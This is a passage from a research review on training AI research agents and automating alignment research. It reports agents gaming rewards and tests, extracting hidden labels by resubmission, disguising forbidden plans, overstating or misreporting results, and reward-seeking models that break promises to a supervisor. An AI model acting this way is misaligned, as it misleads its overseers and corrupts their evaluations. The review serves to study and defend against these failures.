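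In *TIGER*, two PhD researchers each compared 30 ideas from a policy trained on their own ratings with 30 from GPT-4.1. They preferred the trained policy's idea 19 and 17 times respectively, or in 36 of 60 comparisons. If the two sources were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the trained policy would occur about 8% of the time. The three language models preferred their own policies' ideas in 57% to 68% of comparisons. The researchers gave overall preferences and did not score novelty, and the study did not test the ideas by experiment.

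GPT-4.1 is much larger than the 8B policies, so near parity would still be useful to a researcher who wants to keep unpublished ideas on a local machine. But near parity wouldn't show how much the training helped, because that would require a comparison with the untrained 8B model.

### How much help does a model need?

Tests of whether a model can anticipate future research usually give it a hint. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote each research question from a paper published after the cutoff date. Before training, their 14B model scored 62.6 when it saw only the question and 51.3 when it saw only the earlier papers, so the model got most of what it needed from the question.

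*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much of a hint a model needs to arrive at a paper's idea. The model being tested asks a multiple-choice question about the unknown idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has read a summary of the paper, picks the correct answer. If the tested model gave that answer probability *p*, the answer adds −log₂ *p* bits to the hint, so a surprising answer adds more than an expected one. The questions continue until the tested model proposes an idea that a judge accepts as a match.

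One example is ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model first generates a question about the field and gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so that answer adds 1.74 bits. After two more questions, the total is 7.38 bits and the model has reached the idea.

The total also limits how unlikely the idea can be without help. Suppose the model runs alone and answers its own questions at random, using the probabilities it assigned. It will follow the guided path with a probability equal to the product of those probabilities. If the path cost *K* bits, then

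$$P(\text{idea without help}) \ge p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n = 2^{-K}$$

For the ResNet example this is 2 to the power −7.38, or about 1 in 170. The true chance may be higher, because other sequences of answers can lead to the same idea.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing papers that the models might have memorised. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best, needing a median of 69.9 bits, compared with 102.4 for GLM 5.3, an open model. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra for each attempt lowered the median to 55.8 bits, because different papers were easy for different models.

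The models can arrive at the central idea of a future paper, but they need a lot of guidance. If all options were equally likely, naming one of the study's 3,035 topics would take about 11.6 bits and naming one of its 11 types of contribution would take 3.5, so most of the 70 bits probably concern the idea itself. At 55.8 bits, a model is guaranteed only about a 1 in 60 quadrillion chance of reaching the idea unaided.

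That figure is weak evidence about whether a model's own ideas are good. Any field has an enormous number of reasonable ideas, so even an excellent researcher is very unlikely to propose one particular idea. Wen and colleagues make the same point about text, where a model can write well even though it would take thousands of bits to make it produce one specific passage. The figure is also an upper limit, since a better set of questions or a more careful guide could reduce it.

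GPT-5.5 judged whether a proposed idea matched the paper's. To match, the idea had to include the paper's main object of study and the mechanism that defines it, but not its name or every detail. Nobody scored novelty, although a model could not have copied a paper it had never seen. Only the papers' original ideas had been carried out, not the models' versions.

A comparison of GLM 5.2 with GLM 5.3 suggests that further training can lower the cost substantially. Repeating the same test on a model before and after it learns from predicted citations would show whether that training brings its ideas closer to those researchers go on to pursue.

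## What happens when experiments supply the reward or the test?

Experiments are an attractive source of reward because good writing cannot raise a measured result. Models trained on checkable problems in biology and chemistry do well on new problems of the same kind. Training on open-ended machine-learning research has gone less well. In the most detailed attempt, the average idea improved but the best ideas did not. Reviewers had preferred model-written ideas to human ones, but that advantage disappeared when people carried out the ideas.

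### Biology questions with known answers

*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation FutureHouse, provides environments in which an agent practises scientific tasks with tools. In one, the agent answers questions about molecular cloning, such as how many fragments remain after an enzyme cuts a piece of DNA. In another, it searches a collection of papers for a specific finding. Both kinds of question have known answers, so a program can check the agent's responses.

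The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by expert iteration, which is simpler than GRPO. The agent attempts many tasks, the program keeps the successful attempts, the model learns to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. Unlike with GRPO, the model learns nothing from failed attempts.

Expert iteration needs some successful attempts to learn from, and the untrained agent solved only 1% of the cloning tasks. The team therefore first trained it to imitate 2,841 successful attempts by a larger model. Imitation produced most of the improvement, and expert iteration then added 14 points. On the literature questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, again mostly through imitation. That test has only 49 questions, so the standard error on the 72% is about six points.

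Some of what the agent learned about cloning was specific to the benchmark. The tools number positions in a DNA sequence from 0 and the questions number them from 1, so the agent had to learn to convert. It also scored higher on its training questions than on the test questions.

Each attempt by the trained agent cost less than a tenth of a cent, about a hundredth of the price with Claude, so running it many times was affordable. Taking the most common answer from 945 attempts gave 89% on the cloning questions. The best earlier result was 87%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two tests were not exactly matched.

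In a third biology environment, the agent proposes mutations that would make a protein more stable. Physics software called Rosetta estimates the stability, so even a perfect score would not be a laboratory result.

### Chemistry, peroxides and hydrazines

In 2025 FutureHouse applied reinforcement learning to chemistry on a much larger scale. Its model, ether0, has 24 billion parameters and answers each question with a molecule or a reaction. It doesn't search or use tools, so it isn't a research agent. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) first used GRPO to train seven specialist models on different kinds of problem. They then trained one general model to imitate the specialists' correct answers, and trained it further with GRPO on all the kinds of problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its format and answer were both right and,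 with a few exceptions, 0 otherwise.

The training set has 640,730 problems, which the team calls experimentally grounded because chemists had made the molecules in them. The program's check depends on the type of question. For multiple-choice questions about properties such as toxicity or scent, it compares the answer with a laboratory record. For questions about a molecule's formula, it counts atoms. For solubility and proposed synthesis routes, it relies on another model's prediction.

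ether0 beat general-purpose models and human chemists on the open-answer tasks, and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on the multiple-choice ones (50.1% against 52.2%). The clearest comparison concerns predicting what a reaction will produce. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 got 70% of the held-out reactions right. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, got 64.1%. When the team retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's own data, about 60,000 reactions, it stayed below 30%. ether0 had the advantage of starting from a language model that had already read a great deal of text, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole gap.

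The Molecular Transformer also checks ether0's synthesis routes, passing a route if it predicts that the route yields the target molecule. The Transformer gets more than a third of the held-out reactions wrong, so it will sometimes pass a bad route or fail a good one, though its error rate may be lower on the standard reactions behind the synthesis questions. If the Transformer also scores the test, a held-out gain on those tasks has the same weakness as a gain scored by the training judge.

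The policy exploited loose checks. It met a required number of oxygen atoms by inserting peroxides, and raised a molecule's solubility by adding hydrazines. Both groups tend to make a molecule reactive or toxic. Hand-written rules, predictive models and a standard drug-likeness score all failed to keep such molecules out. The team solved this by breaking each proposed molecule into its rings and the small neighbourhood around each atom, and rejecting it unless every piece appears in a molecule that chemists have made.

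The policy then used too many nitro groups, which pass this check because they are common. For the last 50 steps, the team added a reward bonus for correct answers that avoided nitro and several other unwanted groups. The check also rejects any molecule with a ring that nobody has made before, though a chemist might find such a molecule the most interesting answer.

The reward covered only the answer, and the written reasoning got worse during training. The specialist models invented chemicals and mixed in words from other languages. After a language model filtered out reasoning in Arabic, Cyrillic letters appeared instead.

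### Rewarding ideas by running them

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, rewarded machine-learning ideas based on the results of running them. The policy, Qwen3-30B, writes an idea in plain language, a coding model turns it into changes to an existing program, and the system runs the program on GPUs. In one environment, the ideas are ways to improve GRPO training for a small mathematics model, and the reward is that model's accuracy. In the other, they are ways to train a small language model from scratch in 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. An idea earns 0 if its code fails.

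Training raised the average reward from 0.253 to 0.343 in the first environment and from 0.194 to 0.246 in the second, but the best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement. The policy had converged on a few easy ideas. In the second environment, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of the 128 in the last. One replaced a normalisation step with a similar one, and the other averaged recent versions of the model. The Aviary agent's tool use also became less varied with training.

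The higher average reward may only mean that more of the ideas ran. The unmodified language-model program has a loss of 3.255, which would earn a reward of about 0.307. If every working idea had matched it, an average reward of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The policy's reasoning also got shorter during training, and ideas that followed short reasoning were more likely to run. Si and colleagues point out that GRPO improves the average, while a researcher wants one outstanding idea.

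They did not test the trained policy on any other problem or check whether the successful ideas would work on larger models or other data.

The same system found better ideas without any training. The team had stronger models propose ideas, tested the ideas, showed the models the results and asked for more. In the mathematics environment, the best idea reached 69.4%, up from 48.0% for the original program and slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. In the other environment, the best idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record is 2.1. The 69.4% is slightly inflated because the team used the same validation questions to pick the best of hundreds of ideas. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also unfair because the team used a weaker model for the training.

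Training can aim for one best answer instead of a good average. The essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model while it works on one problem. In January 2026 it improved a GPU program used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task called the result "legit" and compared it to the best human solutions, "but executed better". A held-out test matters less here because the faster program is the goal.

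*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) uses execution in a way that takes less compute. It automatically generates machine-learning tasks, each with a dataset, starter code and a scoring program, and trains an agent to imitate GPT-5's attempts at them instead of using reinforcement learning.

### Cheating on measured tasks

An agent that writes the code for an experiment may be able to change what the experiment measures. During early development, Si and colleagues repeatedly found ideas that let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the model. The team fixed the evaluation settings and had the model generate one token at a time in the final test, so it couldn't see later text. In the mathematics environment, they kept the scoring code in a file that the coding model couldn't change.

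Other benchmarks are easier to cheat on. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 agent trajectories on 13 long machine-learning tasks. In four of the tasks, the environment's reward depends only on changes to the task's files, while separate scripts measure the research result. An agent trained on that reward could learn to edit files without improving the result.

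Stronger models may also be better at finding loopholes. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in less time. The starting program took 1.98 seconds, and neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on it. Claude Fable 5 set a new record but also gamed the task's rules.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how far cheating can distort a measurement. It estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Someone has to read the attempts to tell which estimate to believe, and METR considers the measurement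 especially uncertain.

### Do ideas that reviewers like survive execution?

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas by having people carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each received one random idea from a topic they knew, without being told its source. They carried out 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on each. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

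| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model ideas led on all four measures before execution and trailed on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but the evidence that the model ideas ended up worse is weaker. Human ideas had significantly higher final scores on every measure except novelty when each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once. The second analysis is safer because several reviews of one paper aren't independent.

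The change came mainly because reviewers had often assumed before execution that a method would work, and afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The model had also proposed some impractical studies. For six ideas, the researchers had to replace a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these ideas did not change the conclusions.

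All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models and came from a 2024 model, so the gap may be a different size today. The study is still relevant to the trained planners and idea generators, because the people who preferred their output also judged it before anyone had carried it out. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

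### Agents that do the whole project

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method researchers had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of GPU time. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not match SDPO, and they already knew of the method.

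A single target method is a narrow test, because an agent might have found something useful that didn't improve this particular measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) used a broader test. It gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for.

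The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU machines that crashed. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them quickly and wrote up negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

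Language-model reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to judge research reliably could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. They also note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The one outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts was wrong, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

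Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each case. Epoch AI's agents overstated their results, so honest reporting may depend on the model and on how the developers set up the project.

Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some of the team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced mostly the same failures. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also explain the model's poor result in Epoch AI's test. Both studies show how hard the work is, but they used general-purpose models instead of agents trained with the rewards described here,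 so they do not show whether those rewards would help.

### What each kind of reward can cover

Using experiments as a reward takes a lot of compute. In Si, Yang and colleagues' language-model environment, one training step ran 128 ideas on eight GPUs each for 25 minutes, or about 430 GPU hours. The 68 steps would have taken up to 29,000 GPU hours, slightly more than DR Tulu's entire final run, and the policy learned to repeat two ideas. Experiments run by people take even more time per idea. In the ideation–execution study, 43 researchers worked about 4,400 hours in total to produce one score for each of 43 ideas, while a judge can score that many in minutes.

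Measurements also miss much of what makes research good. The authors who rejected the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study complained of badly chosen data, unsupported conclusions and unclear writing, which an accuracy score would not detect. Model reviewers identified many of these problems but gave the papers higher ratings than the experts did.

Policies exploited both measured and judged rewards, but flaws in a measurement are easier to repair. A program can reject peroxides or hide future text from a model every time, but when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick that fooled a judge, the policy found another within 20 steps. This advantage shrinks when a prediction replaces the measurement, as with ether0's solubility scores. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes training research agents on a learned model of what their code would do, instead of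 running it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang suggest something similar for ideas. Either would make training much cheaper, but the policy could learn to fool the predictor, so developers would still need to run some of the experiments as a check.

For now, experiments are probably more useful as an occasional test of policies trained with judges than as a reward. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do the engineering but chose poor experiments, and a good research plan specifies which experiments to run. Developers could therefore test rubric training, such as that in Goel and colleagues' study, by having coding agents carry out plans the model wrote before and after training and comparing the results.

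## What do these results suggest for automated alignment research?

AI agents can already do some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, agents worked on alignment problems whose results a program could score, and they found better methods than the human researchers in the comparison. Neither study trained the agents to do research. The agents improved their methods by trial and error while their weights stayed fixed.

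The rewards now used to train research agents could probably also train a model to plan better alignment experiments, but they are much less suited to deciding whether a new model is safe. Expert reviewers can be wrong about safety without anyone noticing, and a reward based on their judgement would have the same faults.

### A weak teacher and a stronger student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and researchers look for a way to train a stronger model on those labels without passing on the mistakes. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

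$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The models they trained had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Each agent started from a different broad direction, worked in its own sandbox, and shared findings and code with the others. An outside program scored the predictions. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods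 and reached 0.23 at best.

The comparison is uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test set worked more like a validation set, and their best score is partly the result of picking the highest of many attempts.

A better test is whether the ideas work elsewhere. The team tried two of them on mathematics and coding data, changing only the settings. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team then tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4.0 on Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how often the weak labels are wrong for different kinds of example and corrects those labels using the strong model's own guesses. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that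 they didn't elicit the model's guesses well, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they didn't need the weak model. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also extracted hidden labels from the scoring program by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

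Some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions that the team had set aside, because the same patterns appeared throughout the dataset. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have missed them. The team recommends testing every method on entirely new datasets.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner addressed ten alignment problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model.

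An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Before training, a monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The program calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each one, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. Shares of 60%, 60% and 0% have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0. This seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

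On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Some of these unseen benchmarks were closer to the practice benchmarks than others. The one for power seeking used different games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection tested an agent using tools after practice on text tasks.

Petri, an automated audit, gives better evidence. A language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge scores the worst thing the tested model does. The agents' methods improved the audit score for almost every problem, and they also improved it when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Nobody had used the audit to choose these methods, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the same developer as the agents, was both auditor and judge.

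Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents surpassed the human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

This doesn't show that the agents have better ideas, because the researchers couldn't revise their work after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, a fault that a second attempt might have fixed. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They make a firmer case that agents can try many more methods, since an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

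Starting an agent from one of the researchers' ideas made no difference to its results, but in the weak-to-strong study, giving the agents different starting directions made the search faster and raised the final score. This may be because published methods worked better on some problems than on others. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach already in the literature, and it worked. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision worked poorly, so agents that all started from the usual approach were further from a good solution.

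The methods that produced these improvements also made the models worse at following detailed instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of the study, reports declines on all ten problems, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check on general abilities rejected a method only if the drop was larger than about 11 to 13 points, so a method that caused a substantial loss could still pass.

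In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, 2,400 training examples brought the early version to 65% on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising directly for the score on this audit, which covered only the ten problems.

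A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in most of the others it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem. The count includes only the cases the monitor caught, but the team had already closed off many of the unexpected shortcuts seen in the weak-to-strong study.

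### What would carry over to alignment

Agents that search by trial and error need a score for each attempt. Much alignment work instead produces a plan, a literature review or an argument, and the training methods for research agents might help with these.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest using their agents' logs as training data. The logs record every failed idea, which published papers usually leave out. Future agents could learn from them, and a model could learn to predict which experiments will fail. The leaderboards used to train earlier forecasters of research success lack this record of failures.

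Developers could also use Goel and colleagues' method to turn published alignment papers into planning tasks, with rubrics taken from the same papers.

The skills may also transfer. Goel and colleagues found that training on medical papers improved plans for machine learning research, and experts confirmed the gains from training on machine learning papers. Most experimental alignment research is machine learning and involves the same kinds of datasets, training runs and ablations, so it is much closer to other machine learning research than medicine is. The machine learning conference papers used for training presumably already included some alignment work.

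These are reasons to expect better plans for experiments, but they give less reason to expect sound conclusions, partly because few alignment results are known to be right. A rubric drawn from a paper inherits the paper's errors. When a machine learning paper reports that a method raises accuracy, other researchers can rerun the experiment. An alignment paper may report that a detector catches lies in a small model that researchers deliberately trained to lie, but the important claim is that the detector would also work on a more capable model that learned to lie by itself, and nobody can check that yet. A rubric from the paper would still reward plans for using the detector, and training would reinforce this thousands of times. Citation counts can't replace checking the claim, because they fall little after a failed replication.

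Judges also miss subtle errors, as the rising exploitation rates under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge showed. The errors that matter in alignment research may be harder to spot than a missing medical fact. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The tested model may read the file name, infer that it is being tested and behave well. A rubric written from a paper is unlikely to cover file names, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

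The third difficulty is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. Suppose two agents assess whether a model is honest. One describes ten evaluations that the model passed. The other explains that all ten used questions whose answers the model knew a grader could check, so they are weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere. A rubric that lists the relevant evaluations would favour the first report, although the second is more useful. In alignment, "the evidence doesn't settle this" will often be the right answer, but in Qin and colleagues' ivermectin example an answer of that kind scored far below one with an invented figure. Epoch AI's test showed that agents already overstate their results, and such rubrics could encourage them to do so more.

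Developers could reduce this last problem with a reward that, like the multiplied reward in SCORE, drops to zero when a report contains a serious error. This reward works only if the judge recognises the error, so the judge's blind spots are the most serious of the three difficulties.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could make automated alignment research dangerous even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the work.

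Research tasks differ in how well people can check them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, although people may still judge it reliably, as when they decide whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones "for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what a test on today's model implies about a more capable one.

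Training on human approval makes these errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, half of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and half of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 50 of them. If training then removes every error they found, 50 remain, and 45 of those are the kind that people usually miss. When reviewers check new reports with this mixture, they find 9 errors and miss 41. The number of errors they find has fallen from 50 to 9, but the number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41, so the research appears to have improved far more than it has.

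Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have other disadvantages. Agents may make mistakes that people don't expect, use arguments that people can't follow, and produce more work than reviewers can read carefully. They are also more likely to make the same mistakes as each other, because copies of a model share weights and training data.

Shared errors matter most when someone combines many studies into one judgement. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. A safe model always passes the test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the probability of scheming starts at 50% and the model passes all ten tests, the probability falls to about 0.1%, provided the tests are independent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and any model would pass, the probability of scheming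 is still about 9%, even though every paper reported its result accurately.

In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like this, but an alignment error may become apparent only after a company has released a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that agents must do these tasks well the first time.

The paper argues that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones, but it doesn't measure this. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Researchers caught these cases, so they show that models mislead their users but not that reviewers would miss it. The expert reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no trouble finding faults in the agents' papers, though they had already answered the same questions themselves.

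Jan Leike of Anthropic, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, gives the best reply in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, researchers need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. They could read and understand such a model's work because it would fall within their own expertise. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model at their level could too.

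Leike also thinks that people can measure much of the work. For example, the performance gap recovered measures progress on weak-to-strong supervision, and automated audits measure how a finished model behaves. Where no measure exists, developers could write a rubric, see how agents exploit it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. Agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and replicating them. Even without taste, agents that did all the engineering would save researchers a great deal of time. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes the related argument that much experimental alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

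This reply works well for studies that a human team could have carried out and has time to check. It is weaker for the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Replicating a result ten times with the same model guards against chance errors but not against a mistaken assumption that all ten runs share. A model that only matches people on a task they systematically get wrong will also be wrong. Refining a rubric may not be enough, since Lyu and colleagues' policy learned a new trick soon after they blocked the first. Leike accepts part of this, writing that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year.

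Jacob Pfau, who wrote the paper with Bowkis, raises another objection in a comment on the forum post *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. Every part of a research project involves small judgements, from how to organise the code to which results to plot, so people can't separate out the fuzzy tasks and check only those. Most of these choices probably make little difference, but the choice of file name in the scheming test could spoil the whole experiment.

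For now, the two sides mostly agree that agents should do the measurable work and people should decide what it means. They disagree about whether people can safely hand over that decision later.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model is trying to do. Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly, and its behavior can look good. For example, a coding agent might decide not to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to notice. It hasn't hacked the reward, but it might cheat when it believes nobody is checking.

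In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership of OpenAI, its developer, values honesty. The other learned the reverse. A model that cares about its developer's wishes should follow the leadership in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader. They instilled these beliefs through training because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as part of a test.

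The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
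|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version could be very honest, but only when it expected honesty to be rewarded. The team also tested the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

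The researchers give two reasons why this matters for safety. First, a reward-seeker will do well on alignment tests if it works out what they reward, so a good score does not show that it would behave well elsewhere. Second, training against bad behaviour may teach it only what graders want in that setting. An automated alignment researcher with this trait would produce work that its reviewers approve of. That would be good research on tasks where reviewers are reliable, but on other tasks it would aim for whatever convinces them, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

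Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at first, sufficiently varied training can make it dominant.

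A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10 of using a skill that suits one kind of task, and odds of 1 to 1,000 of reasoning about what the grader wants. Both earn a high reward, and ten rounds of practice double the odds of either. After 100 rounds on a single kind of task, both odds have grown about a thousandfold, so the skill is still 100 times ahead. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each needing its own skill, each skill gets ten rounds and reaches odds of 1 to 5. Reasoning about the grader helps in all ten, so it gets all 100 rounds and reaches odds of about 1 to 1. This calculation is simplified, because in real training a good skill for one task often helps with another, and research skills in particular should carry over.

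The o3 result doesn't seem to apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. However, this was one person's course project, and the amount and kind of training may have differed a good deal from o3's. Højmark and colleagues used models without safety training, on coding tasks and promises, and didn't test an agent doing research.

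The prediction is still a problem for developers of research agents, who may combine tasks with known answers, rubrics, predicted citations and measured experiments to teach broad skills. Each of these rewards has flaws, and a model that learns to work out what each grader rewards will do well on all of them. Developers could run a test like Højmark and colleagues' at intervals during training, alongside the usual check with a stronger judge. The check alone would miss a reward-seeker that correctly guesses a good judge's standards, because the two judges' scores would not differ.

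### Which training suits which task

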